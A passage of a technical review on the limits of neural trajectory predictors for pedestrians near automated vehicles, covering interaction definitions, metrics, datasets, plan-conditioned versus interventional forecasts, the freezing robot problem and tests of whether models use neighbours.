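# Limits of deep-learning trajectory prediction for pedestrians: communication and feedback between road users

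## Trajectory predictors and interaction between road users

A trajectory predictor is a model that takes the recent positions of people and vehicles, sometimes together with a street map or other inputs, and outputs their likely positions up to about eight seconds ahead. Automated vehicles depend on such models, most of which are now neural networks that learn from recordings of real traffic and crowds. Predicting the path of a person walking along an empty pavement is easy, but prediction gets harder when a person's next step depends on what somebody else does.

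A woman stands at the kerb of a street with no signal or marked crossing as a car approaches at 50 km/h. To work out whether it will let her go first, she can judge its distance, its speed and the time it would need to reach her (the "time to collision"), and watch for braking. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) identifies distance and time to collision as the most critical of these cues, and also lists braking. The driver is trying to work out whether she will step out, and can go by her position, the direction of her head and whether she is edging towards the road. Neither can see what the other has decided, and quite possibly neither has decided yet.

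### Interaction, feedback and communication

Researchers used the word "interaction" loosely for years. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) tied it to a space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer could reasonably conclude that two or more road users intend to occupy the same place at the same time in the near future. An interaction is a situation in which the observer can interpret the behaviour of at least two of them as a response to that conflict.

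By this definition, at least two road users must adapt. If the woman waits and the driver goes past without changing speed or paying her any attention, only she has adapted, so no interaction took place. But the driver may have seen her and then looked away on purpose to make it plain that he would not yield, and one could count that as an interaction. The classification depends on how much the observer can see. Paths and brake lights are enough to classify many cases, while others require finely measured trajectories or even the road users' eye movements.

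Feedback occurs when one road user's action changes another's, which in turn changes the first one's. For example, a car slows slightly, and a woman waiting to cross leans forward. The driver takes this as a sign that she is going and brakes harder, and she crosses. Had the car held its speed, she might have stayed where she was. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review that deals mainly with drivers, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat this continuous loop as what makes social interaction harder to model than a driver's response to parked cars or traffic lights.

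Road users in this feedback loop exchange information through their behaviour, which Markkula and colleagues divide into implicit and explicit communication. Implicit communication is behaviour that changes a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal, such as early braking or a step towards the road. Explicit communication only informs others, as with a wave, a horn, a flash of headlights or a spoken word. It includes external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, symbols or sounds that indicate to people outside an automated vehicle what it will do. Wang and colleagues note that drivers often prefer implicit communication.

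Gaze counts as implicit communication under this definition, because turning one's head to look at a driver also changes what one perceives. An automated vehicle usually has no equivalent signal, because its sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect. Unless the car has an eHMI, a pedestrian has to judge from its movement whether it has noticed her.

### Why the car needs a forecast

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second. Braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres and 4.6 seconds to stop, so a smooth stop for a pedestrian at the kerb has to begin before the pedestrian moves. Human drivers do this by anticipating what pedestrians will do. In an automated vehicle, according to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), the predictor passes its forecasts to the planner, the software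 that chooses the car's path. The planner discards candidate paths that may end in a collision and picks a safe one from the rest.

Forecast errors in either direction cause problems. Predicting that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb is dangerous if she steps out. A car that expects everybody at every kerb to step out will drive very slowly, and Markkula and colleagues list congestion and human frustration among the results of overcautious automated driving. Pedestrians are also hard to predict because they stop abruptly to check a phone, turn aside to greet someone, or hesitate halfway across. The same past movement can lead to several plausible futures, so most predictors output more than one.

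### Three parts of a predictor

In *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025), the task takes the form of a single function:

$$\hat{Y}_{1},\dots,\hat{Y}_{K} = f(X_{\text{own}},\; X_{\text{others}},\; S)$$

Here $X_{\text{own}}$ is the person's observed path, $X_{\text{others}}$ holds the observed paths of the neighbours, $S$ is information about the scene (a map, camera images, laser scans), and the outputs are $K$ possible futures. In most designs, $f$ has three parts.

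The history encoder turns each road user's recent positions into a list of numbers that summarises how that road user has been moving. The interaction encoder combines the neighbours' summaries into another list, which represents their influence. The decoder uses the road user's own summary and this combined list, and usually the map, to produce one or more future paths. These components are not always separate. *Beyond Self-Play* (2026) describes Wayformer, a widely used predictor, as one encoder that fuses histories, neighbours and map into a joint description of the scene and one decoder that turns this into trajectories.

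*Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a pedestrian predictor with only 140,000 adjustable parameters. The model represents the people and vehicles in the scene as a table of eight rows, keeping only the nearest ones when the scene is crowded. Each row has 21 numbers, one for the type of road user and twenty for its horizontal position at ten moments over the last second. A second table lists up to 100 short line segments from the map within 20 metres, such as lane edges and crosswalks. The decoder uses both tables to produce a single path six seconds long. The model receives the approaching car in the example as a type code and ten points. It can recover the car's speed and braking from the spacing of the points, but not a wave from the driver.

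### From social forces to transformers

Researchers wrote the interaction part by hand at first. Helbing and Molnár (1998), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, modelled a walker as if forces acted on the body, while stressing that these stand for the walker's own motivation. In outline:

$$\text{change of velocity} = \frac{v^0\vec{e}-\vec{v}}{\tau} + \text{repulsion (people, walls)} + \text{attraction} + \text{noise}$$

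In Helbing and Molnár's social force model, the first term adjusts the walker's velocity $\vec{v}$ toward a desired velocity, with preferred speed $v^0$ in the direction $\vec{e}$ of the goal, over a time $\tau$ set to half a second. Repulsion from other people and from walls falls off exponentially with distance, and influences from outside the field of view count half. In simulations, crowds formed lanes by walking direction, and two groups that met at a narrow door took turns going through. Helbing and Molnár noted that this involved no strategy, since their walkers reacted more or less automatically. The model includes foresight only through an oval of personal space that extends ahead of each walker in the direction of travel.

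Such models are still used for crowds and building design. In *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods*, Korbmacher and Tordeux (2021) found that deep learning's accuracy on paths over a few metres and a few seconds had put the older approach in doubt, but that neural networks had not yet been shown to reproduce large crowds. They write that the shift began with one model.

That model came from *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016). An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a running summary called its hidden state. Alahi and colleagues ran one LSTM per person, all with the same weights, and connected them through "social pooling". At each time step, this method lays a grid around a person, adds up the previous hidden states of the neighbours in each cell, and feeds the result into that person's LSTM. The network therefore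 receives a rough layout of who is nearby and a summary of how they have been moving. They also tested a simpler version that recorded only whether each cell was occupied. They reasoned that this version could learn to avoid an immediate collision but could not smoothly change a path to avoid a later one.

At each step, the model outputs five numbers that describe a bell-shaped distribution over a pedestrian's next position. To predict further ahead, it uses its own predicted positions for everyone in the scene as the next input. So a limited kind of feedback was there from the start, but only among predicted pedestrians, because the model did not include cars.

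The grid left out everyone beyond its edge. *Social Attention* (2017) replaced it with attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each other person in the scene, near or far. Graph networks came next, treating every road user as a node and every relation between two of them as a link that carries information. This form suits asymmetric relations, according to *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods for Urban Scenarios* (Zhang and Berger, 2023), and the relation between a pedestrian and a car is asymmetric. From 2020, transformers, the architecture behind large language models, took over from LSTMs and applied attention across time as well as across people. One early transformer outperformed its LSTM predecessors without an interaction encoder, a first hint that predictors may not use this component even when they have one.

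Most of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 build on these transformers. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) and *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) cite several, including MTR v3, which won the 2024 motion prediction challenge on Waymo's data. MotionLM generates the movement of several road users piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Others borrow techniques from image generation. MotionDiffuser uses diffusion, which refines random noise into a path, and TrajFlow uses a related technique called flow matching.

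The models also differ in what they forecast. A marginal prediction concerns one road user and averages over everything the others might do. A joint prediction covers several road users together and keeps their futures consistent, so the woman crosses in the versions where the car stops. Some models forecast one road user given a particular future of another. *PV-WM* (2026) describes these families and observes that all of them keep pedestrians at "agent-level resolution", as single moving objects without limbs or posture, which it tries to add.

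### How researchers score a forecast

The usual measures are distances in metres. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and real position, averaged over all forecast moments, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one. For a forecast of $T$ steps,

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert$$

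and researchers then average both over all the pedestrians in the test. For models that output several futures, minADE and minFDE count only the best of them.

Suppose the woman does step out, and after one, two and three seconds she is 1, 2 and 3 metres into the road. A predictor gives two forecasts. In forecast A she stays at the kerb, so the errors are 1, 2 and 3 metres, the ADE is 2 metres and the FDE is 3. In forecast B she crosses a little more slowly and reaches 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 metres, so the ADE is 0.2 metres and the FDE is 0.3. The model's minADE and minFDE are therefore 0.2 and 0.3 metres, which are excellent scores. They would be the same if the model had given forecast A a probability of 90 per cent, although a planner that relied on the likelier forecast would have driven on.

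Negative log likelihood is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened, so lower is better. If the only outcomes are crossing and not crossing, and the pedestrian crosses, a model that gave crossing 10 per cent scores $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, and one that gave it 90 per cent scores about 0.1. For positions on a plane, the calculation uses a probability density, which can exceed 1, so good scores can be negative. Alahi and colleagues trained *Social LSTM* by minimising this score.

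The choice of measure can distort comparisons between models. Zhang and Berger report that ADE on the most popular pedestrian benchmark fell from 0.72 metres for *Social LSTM* to 0.18 metres for AgentFormer, a 2021 transformer. Some of that improvement comes from a change in measurement, because the *Social LSTM* figure is the error of a single forecast and the AgentFormer figure is the error of the best of twenty.

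### What the recordings contain

Models learn whatever interaction is in their training data, and datasets differ considerably in the interaction they contain. The figures below come from Zhang and Berger and from Uhlemann and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Seconds observed / forecast | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | Overhead video of walking crowds, about 1,500 pedestrians in five scenes | 3.2 / 4.8 | Not considered |
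| Stanford Drone | Drone video of 20 scenes on a university campus, over 11,000 road users | 3.2 / 4.8 | Some, with cyclists; mainly non-traffic settings |
| nuScenes | Urban traffic, recorded from a vehicle, with maps | 2 / 6 | Many |
| Argoverse 2 | Over 250,000 traffic scenes of 11 seconds, with maps | 5 / 6 | Many |
| Waymo Open Motion | Urban traffic, recorded from a vehicle, with maps | 1 / 8 | Many |
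| JAAD | Over 300 clips of 5 to 15 seconds from in-car cameras, 686 pedestrians with behaviour labels | Varies by study | The recording car and nearby traffic |
| PIE | Over six hours of in-car video, 1,842 pedestrians with behaviour labels | Varies by study | The recording car and nearby traffic |

ETH-UCY dates from 2007 and 2009 and remained the standard test for pedestrian predictors long after research had turned to driving. Good results on it show that a model can forecast how pedestrians move among other pedestrians. Zhang and Berger consider it unsuitable for judging performance in automated driving because it records crowds, not traffic.

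The driving datasets have the opposite problem, because vehicles dominate them. Argoverse 2 is large, but its standard validation set, which researchers use to check a model during development, has only 1,572 pedestrian tracks. Uhlemann and colleagues extracted more than a million pedestrian samples from the same recordings by requiring one second of observed movement instead of five, which let them keep many short tracks that the original rules exclude.

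Researchers use JAAD and PIE mainly for a different task, crossing-intention prediction, which means predicting whether a pedestrian will cross rather than exactly where she will be at each moment. The prediction is usually yes or no, so they score it by measures such as accuracy or average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks true crossers above the rest. On JAAD, average precision rose from 0.63 for the first baseline to 0.90 for the best model in Zhang and Berger's review.

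Many studies use "intention" to mean the action that followed, because nobody can observe an intention directly. The PIE dataset instead estimates intention by averaging the judgments of several people who watched each clip and decided whether the pedestrian meant to cross. Intention and action can differ when a pedestrian meets a car at the kerb. A woman who badly wants to cross but lets the car go first has the intention and does not cross, and a path predictor that forecast "stays at the kerb" would still score perfectly.

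Models for the two tasks also use different inputs. Of the 67 models in Zhang and Berger's review, 44 predict trajectories, 17 predict intention and 6 do both. The trajectory models handle many road users at once but rely mostly on past positions and make little use of posture or appearance. The intention models use camera images and body pose, but most describe the traffic through hand-picked features of a single vehicle, such as its speed or distance.

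## Why past motion does not settle how a pedestrian will react

All of a predictor's inputs end when it makes the forecast, but a pedestrian's decision at the kerb will depend partly on how the car moves over the next two seconds. The forecast therefore depends on how the predictor treats the car's future motion. Researchers treat it in four ways, which can give very different results from the same recordings.

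### Four kinds of forecast

Let $H$ be everything observed so far, $Y$ the pedestrian's future, and $E$ the future of the ego vehicle, which makes the forecast and uses it to plan its driving.

A marginal prediction answers the question "what will she probably do?":

$$P(Y\mid H)=\sum_{e}P(Y\mid E=e,H)\,P(E=e\mid H)$$

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard prediction task as finding the distribution of one road user's future given everybody's past. For a pedestrian near a car, that distribution sums over the car's possible actions, weighting each by how often cars took it in the recordings. Most benchmarks also score forecasts made without the ego vehicle's plan, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025).

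A joint prediction, $P(Y,E\mid H)$, gives a planner the probability of each combination of two road users' futures, $Y$ and $E$, given their past motion $H$. One can factor it as $P(E\mid H)\,P(Y\mid E,H)$, a forecast for one road user times a forecast for the other given the first. *Conditional Goal-oriented Trajectory Prediction for Interacting Vehicles with Vectorized Representation* (2022) uses this factorization for pairs of vehicles.

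A plan-conditioned prediction, $P(Y\mid E=e,H)$, assumes one particular future $e$ of the car. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) presents it as the answer to "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Strictly speaking, a model trained on recordings only estimates what pedestrians did on those occasions when the car went on to do $e$.

An interventional prediction, $P(Y\mid do(E=e),H)$, estimates what the pedestrian would do if something forced the car to do $e$, which is what the planner needs to know. The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines an intervention as replacing the rule that normally determines the chosen variable with a fixed value and leaving every other rule unchanged. Here,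 the car brakes or keeps going regardless of what its driver has noticed, while the pedestrian reacts in her usual way.

### One hundred encounters

In an invented example, 100 pedestrians each meet a car at a kerb, and the recorded paths look alike up to the moment of the forecast. Forty of the pedestrians step out whatever the car does, and the driver brakes every time. The other 60 wait to see what the car does. Drivers yield to 20 of them, and 16 of those 20 cross. Drivers do not yield to the other 40, and 2 of those 40 cross.

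A joint forecast divides 100 encounters into 56 in which the car brakes and the pedestrian crosses, 4 in which it brakes and she stays, 2 in which it keeps going and she crosses, and 38 in which it keeps going and she stays. In total 58 pedestrians cross, so the marginal chance of crossing is 0.58. The chance is 56 out of 60, or 0.93, given observed braking, and 2 out of 40, or 0.05, given no braking.

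The interventional figures require going back to the two groups. Among the encounters in which drivers kept going, none of the pedestrians belonged to the group that steps out regardless. Among all encounters, 40 per cent did. So

$$P(\text{cross}\mid \text{no braking})=0\times 1+1\times 0.05=0.05$$

$$P(\text{cross}\mid do(\text{no braking}))=0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0.05=0.43$$

The same calculation for forced braking gives $0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0.8=0.88$.

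| Chance that the pedestrian crosses | Car brakes | Car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Plan-conditioned | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Interventional | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Suppose the planner may keep going whenever the predicted chance of crossing is below 10 per cent. Using the plan-conditioned figure of 0.05, it drives on, and 43 pedestrians in 100 step in front of the car instead of the predicted 5. The recorded drivers who kept going did so because the pedestrian in front of them was going to wait, but the model's predictions treat the car's motion as the cause of the waiting. The marginal figure of 0.58 leaves out the car's influence, yet it would have kept the car from driving on. The error for braking is small (0.93 against 0.88), so nearly all the overconfidence is in predictions for the more assertive plan.

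The figures 0.88 and 0.43 depend on the assumption that, among the 60 waiting pedestrians, those to whom drivers yielded and those whom drivers passed would have reacted alike if drivers had treated them the same way. This may be false, since drivers may yield to the people who look keenest to cross. Without the assumption, the data only set limits. Under forced braking, 56 pedestrians cross for certain and the 40 whom drivers passed could add from 0 to 40, which gives a range of 0.56 to 0.96. With braking ruled out, 42 cross for certain and 20 are unknown, which gives a range of 0.42 to 0.62, and even the bottom of that range is more than eight times 0.05.

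The example also stipulates how the determined pedestrians would react to a car that kept going towards them. No recording could show this, because drivers braked for all 40 of these pedestrians. A larger dataset from the same drivers would not fill that gap.

### Reactions to a future that has not happened

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, brought this distinction to trajectory prediction with an example involving only vehicles. A human-driven car and a robot car each start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. In the simulation, the car that would arrive sooner has priority, so the robot would normally give way. Instead it accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. Tang and colleagues calculated what the human driver does given that the robot was observed following this path, and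 compared the result with 10,000 simulated runs in which the robot simply followed it.

When the forecast is conditioned on the robot's plan to accelerate, it predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. In the simulated runs, the human sometimes did not yield, some runs ended in collisions, and drivers who did yield braked much later than forecast. A robot that normally gives way would accelerate like this mainly when the human had already slowed, so conditioning on the acceleration selects those cases. The forecast in effect assumes that the driver knew the robot's plan in advance.

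Tang and colleagues looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, a neural predictor that can take the ego vehicle's future path as an extra input. They used the nuScenes recordings of urban traffic and split the car's six-second future into three parts of two seconds. They used Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among inputs, to measure how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. Nobody can react in the first two seconds to what a car does later, so the two later parts should contribute nothing. In the original model, each contributed about a third as much as the first part. The leak came from a component that fed a summary of the car's whole future into the model at the start. When they blocked this leak, the later contributions fell to zero.

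The leaky model nevertheless scored better than the repaired one. Its negative log likelihood was 13.4 per cent better than that of a model not given the car's future, compared with 4.8 per cent for the repaired version, while both improved minADE equally. The recorded drivers were reacting to the people around them, so their later movements carry information about what those people had already done, and a model that uses this information scores better when tested against recordings. On average, the leak reduced final displacement error by only about a centimetre per segment. Tang and colleagues expect the harm to appear mainly in highly interactive scenes, which make up a small share of traffic, but they did not measure it on the road.

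Later models build in the rule that the future may not affect the past. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) calls this rule causal consistency and forecasts in stages to satisfy it. *MotionLM* (2023), which generates movement step by step, measures the effect of breaking it. On Waymo's set of interacting pairs, step-by-step conditioning on another road user's path raised the model's average precision by 3.7 per cent over a marginal forecast, while revealing the whole path at the start raised it by about 8 per cent. The additional gain comes from information that no real road user has. For example, *MotionLM* notes that when one car follows another, a model that receives the follower's whole path can treat the follower's braking as a cause of the leader's.

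Forecasting step by step solves only part of the problem. Suppose that in the 100 encounters the 40 determined pedestrians step out first and the drivers brake afterwards. A step-by-step model then gives the correct probability, 0.43, because it predicts that 40 step out at the first step and only then uses the car's steady speed to lower the odds for the other 60. But a driver may brake first, after noticing a glance or a shift of weight that the model's inputs leave out. In that case, a car that holds its speed already indicates a patient pedestrian in the data, and the model returns 0.05 again. The model would still pass the test that Tang and colleagues devised, because no later information affects its earlier predictions. The error comes from a hidden common cause, a cue that influenced the driver and also predicted the pedestrian's movement. Models that receive only positions can make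 this error whenever drivers respond to anything else.

Tang and colleagues call temporal independence only a basic requirement. A planner may need predictions for any manoeuvre, and they consider it generally infeasible for a model trained on recordings to be accurate for all of them. They suggest a detector that flags plans too unlike the training data.

Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026), in *BranchDrive*, simulate some of the missing cases. At each of 606 decision points in the CARLA driving simulator, they recorded what an expert driver did, then replayed the route twelve times, each time accelerating, braking, steering left or steering right at one of three strengths for 2.5 seconds. A model trained on these data can compare outcomes that ordinary logs never contain. The replays restart the route instead of restoring the simulator's exact state, so Khanzada and colleagues do not claim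 exact causal effects. Their models forecast the car's own path, and the people around the car are also simulated. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that conditioning on an action inside a simulated model does not by itself establish how the real world would respond.

### The freezing robot problem

Plan-conditioned forecasts can make a vehicle too bold. Forecasts that leave out the vehicle's influence on pedestrians can stop it from moving at all, which Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. In a complex enough crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could walk through.

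Engineers had blamed uncertainty. The further ahead a forecast reaches, the larger the area where each person might be, until these areas cover all the free space. The obvious cure was a sharper forecast for each person. Trautman and Krause argued that this would not help, and the slides of Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, set out the reasoning as a bound. No plan can have a lower expected cost than one chosen with complete knowledge of how the crowd will move:

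$$\text{expected cost of any plan}\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{f} J(f\mid z_{1:T})\big]$$

Here $f$ is the robot's path, $J$ is its cost, including the risk of collision, and $z_{1:T}$ are the observations of everybody from now to the end of the period. In a dense crowd, people walk too close together for the robot to fit between them, so even this minimum cost is too high. Better forecasts of individuals only bring the planner closer to that minimum. Real pedestrians get through because others move aside for them, and a forecast leaves this out if it assumes that people's paths do not depend on the robot. A car at a busy crossing without signals has the same problem if its forecasts show each pedestrian continuing as though the car were not there.

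Trautman and Patel reject the fix of assuming that others will give way to whatever the robot does, because it implies that the robot controls the crowd and produces an "overaggressive and potentially dangerous" machine. They prefer to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and to forecast everybody jointly, so that each makes some room for the others. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two failures in car traffic. Planners that predict first and plan afterwards tend to freeze, while conditioning the predictions on the car's plan treats the car as leader and everybody else as follower, which may bias it towards aggression.

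In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues ran a real robot through human crowds 488 times. A planner that forecast people's movements independently of the robot was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs. A cooperative planner was unsafe in 21 of 108, about a third of the rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the autonomous planners consistently failed. Human operators steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density. The experiment is good evidence that people make room for a slow robot, but it does not establish that they would do so for a car.

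### Forecasting again ten times a second

One practical way to handle pedestrians' reactions is to replan frequently. The planner executes only the first fraction of a second of each plan, then observes the scene again, makes a new forecast and replans. If a pedestrian reacts to the car, the next observations include that reaction. The predictor therefore does not need to model the feedback between road users, provided its forecasts stay accurate until the next update.

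*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested a self-balancing robot in a room of 3.6 by 4.5 metres with up to three people. The robot re-planned ten times a second, using either a neural predictor called S-GAN or the assumption that everybody keeps their current velocity. With twenty sampled futures, S-GAN was clearly more accurate, with an average error of 0.26 metres against 0.39 when people walked naturally. The robot's safety and travel time did not differ significantly between the two methods, although participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with S-GAN.

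Results from car traffic are consistent with this. The planner PDM-Closed, from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), assumes that every vehicle and pedestrian keeps a constant velocity. It still scores 92 out of 100 on a standard set of scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving, where the best planners of 2026 score 93 to 94. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) tested different forecasts in the same planner. On a set of hard scenarios, forecasts that ignored the car's plan did as well as forecasts that took it into account. The forecasts that used the plan led, by about 4 points, only in 30 scenarios where the car changes lanes in traffic and other drivers have to make room.

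A planner may do worse with better forecasts. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) gave several planners the true future movements of other road users and found no improvement overall. In one scene, a planner with perfect forecasts hit a pedestrian on a crossing whom it had avoided when using its own inaccurate forecasts. The result is as much evidence that these planners use forecasts badly as that they don't need them. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of vehicle traffic, found a closer link between forecasts and plans. For each of three driving models, altering the internal forecast of a nearby vehicle changed the planned path in well over half the cases, although some plans stayed sound when the forecast was wrong.

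In nuPlan's "reactive" mode, simulated drivers respond to the car, but pedestrians replay their recorded paths. A predictor that anticipates pedestrians' reactions therefore gains no advantage from doing so, which partly explains why constant-velocity forecasts do well in nuPlan. Poddar and colleagues did use real people, but with 10 to 20 runs per method, they could easily have missed a small difference in safety.

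Speed also matters more than the rate of re-planning. The robot in the room moved at 0.8 metres per second and could stop within a step. A car braking hard from 50 km/h, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres and 1.7 seconds to stop. A planner running at ten cycles a second makes 17 new forecasts in that time, but none of them shortens the stopping distance. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is closer than 12 metres, only an earlier forecast could have helped, and it would have had to give the probability that she would step out if the car kept its speed. For that case, the plan-conditioned figure was 0.05 and the interventional figure was 0.43.

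Re-planning does not prevent freezing either. Mustafa and colleagues describe how a driver trying to merge inches forward, and the reaction of the next car reveals whether it will yield. If forecasts are the same whatever the car does, inching has no value to the planner, so the car stays put and each new cycle starts from the same blocked scene. *Winding Through* (2021) uses constant-velocity forecasts in its own re-planning controller, but acknowledges that they cannot represent cooperation, so robots that rely on them freeze or fall into the "reciprocal dance", in which two walkers keep dodging to the same side. To compensate, it adds a term to the controller's objective function based on how people's paths wind around one another.

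The argument that the vehicle can re-plan is therefore strongest when the vehicle is slow or when others can carry on regardless of it, and weakest at the kerb, where a fast car has to decide whether to stop before the pedestrian decides whether to cross.

### When the vehicle changes what it predicts

A forecast learned from recordings also depends on how the recorded drivers behaved. The marginal crossing probability of 0.58 holds for drivers who yield to one waiting pedestrian in three, as those in the example did. If an automated car yielded to everybody, 88 of the 100 pedestrians would cross. If it braked only for people already stepping out, 43 would. The predictor is wrong for both cars, even though the pedestrians are the same, because neither car yields at the rate the recorded drivers did.

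Such a car may also produce evidence that its forecasts are good. If the predictor forecasts that one of the 60 pedestrians who wait for the car will cross, the car brakes, and she crosses four times out of five. If it forecasts that she will wait, the car keeps going, and she waits 95 per cent of the time. Either forecast looks accurate in the car's log because the car's response helped to make it true.

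Over a longer period, pedestrians can learn. Suppose half of the 60 discover that this kind of car always stops, and begin to step out without waiting. They have the same incentive as a player in the game of chicken, who does better by going first once the other player is known to give way. Now 70 of the 100 step out regardless, and if the car were to keep going, the chance of crossing would be $0.7+0.3\times 0.05$, or about 0.72. The earlier interventional figure of 0.43 was correct when calculated but is now wrong, because the $do$ operation holds the pedestrians' habits fixed. It is hard to say how fast such habits form around robots. *Winding Through* describes human responses to robots as poorly understood and often driven by novelty, so a person's first reactions may not last.

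Training in simulation addresses part of the shift. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the model's own predictions to control the simulated car, so the model learns from situations its earlier actions led to, including ones the recorded drivers never got into. How much that helps with pedestrians depends on whether simulated pedestrians respond to an unfamiliar driving style as real people would.

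## Whether predictors use the other road users in the scene

A predictor can forecast how a pedestrian will respond to a car or another walker only if its output depends on what that car or walker is doing. Most designs since *Social LSTM* include an interaction encoder, but a model can have one and still produce nearly the same forecast when the neighbours are removed from its input. Researchers have tested for this by comparing networks against a rule that ignores other road users, by giving networks extra information about the neighbours, and by deleting people and vehicles from recorded scenes.

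### A rule that ignores everyone else

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the neural networks of the time with a rule that repeats a person's last recorded step. It tested them on the ETH-UCY recordings of walking crowds, which give each person's position every 0.4 seconds. If a woman moved half a metre east in the last 0.4 seconds, the rule predicts that she will move another half metre east in each of the next twelve steps, which puts her 6 metres away after 4.8 seconds. The rule needs no training and uses no information about neighbours, obstacles or her earlier path.

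| Method | Neighbours in the input | Forecasts per person | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED, a recurrent network | No | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM | Yes | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Constant velocity, random changes of direction | No | Best of 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| S-GAN, its best version | No | Best of 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie | Yes, with images of the scene | Best of 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

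The rule had the lowest error in both groups. In the second group, it turned the predicted direction by a random angle, typically up to about 25 degrees, and was scored on the best of twenty predictions. This scoring favors widely spread predictions, so a model can score well on a swerve it had no way to predict.

The comparison is less reliable for the networks that use neighbours. Schöller and colleagues ran RED and S-GAN themselves, but took the figures for SR-LSTM and SoPhie from the papers that introduced them. They also scored some paths shorter than the full 4.8 seconds, which tends to lower the error. If the SR-LSTM figure covers only full-length paths, part of the 6-centimetre gap comes from the choice of test cases.

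The networks also lost accuracy for a reason unrelated to interaction. Researchers train on four of the five ETH-UCY scenes and test on the fifth. In the Hotel scene, most people walk vertically across the image, while in the other four most walk horizontally. A simple network trained on raw positions learned to predict horizontal movement, and its error on Hotel was 1.59 metres. When Schöller and colleagues trained it on relative movements and rotated the training paths at random, that error fell to 0.30 metres, and its average error over all scenes fell from 0.74 to 0.42 metres. This training made the networks almost as accurate as the rule.

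The networks gained just as little from the earlier part of a person's path. When Schöller and colleagues cut the input from the full observed history to the last step alone, the average error stayed at about 0.4 metres. This is a bad sign for predicting encounters at the kerb, because slowing down only shows across several steps. A model that relies on the last step cannot distinguish a pedestrian who is slowing to let a car pass from one who has been walking at that speed all along.

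### Giving a network the neighbours' real future

A network might fail to benefit from neighbours because it has to guess where they will go. Schöller and colleagues removed this difficulty in one of three versions they trained of each of two networks. The first version received no information about neighbours, the second received the observed paths of the twelve nearest neighbours, and the third received those neighbours' true positions over the whole forecast period. A predictor in a car could not have this information about the future, but the third version indicates roughly how much a network could gain from a perfect forecast of its neighbours' movements.

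| Average ADE (m) | No neighbours | Neighbours' past | Neighbours' true future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| RED | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Both networks did worst when given the neighbours' past motion, and even giving them the neighbours' true future positions did not reduce the average error. In one scene, the simple network predicted a path straight into a group of people standing still, although its input included their future positions. Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions are either too complex to predict from past motion or have too little effect to change the average error.

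A third possibility is that these particular networks were bad at extracting the information. The true future of twelve neighbours adds 288 numbers to the input, and the simple network's first layer had only 60 units. Its design did not encode that a person two metres ahead matters more than one behind, so it had to learn this from ETH-UCY, which has fewer than 2,000 pedestrians. The experiment is good evidence that adding neighbours does not help by itself, but weaker evidence about networks with a purpose-built interaction encoder.

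### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Makansi and colleagues tested models that do have such encoders. Like Tang and colleagues, they used Shapley values to measure how much each input reduced the forecast error. Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs (the person's own past and each neighbour), and the winnings are the reduction in error.

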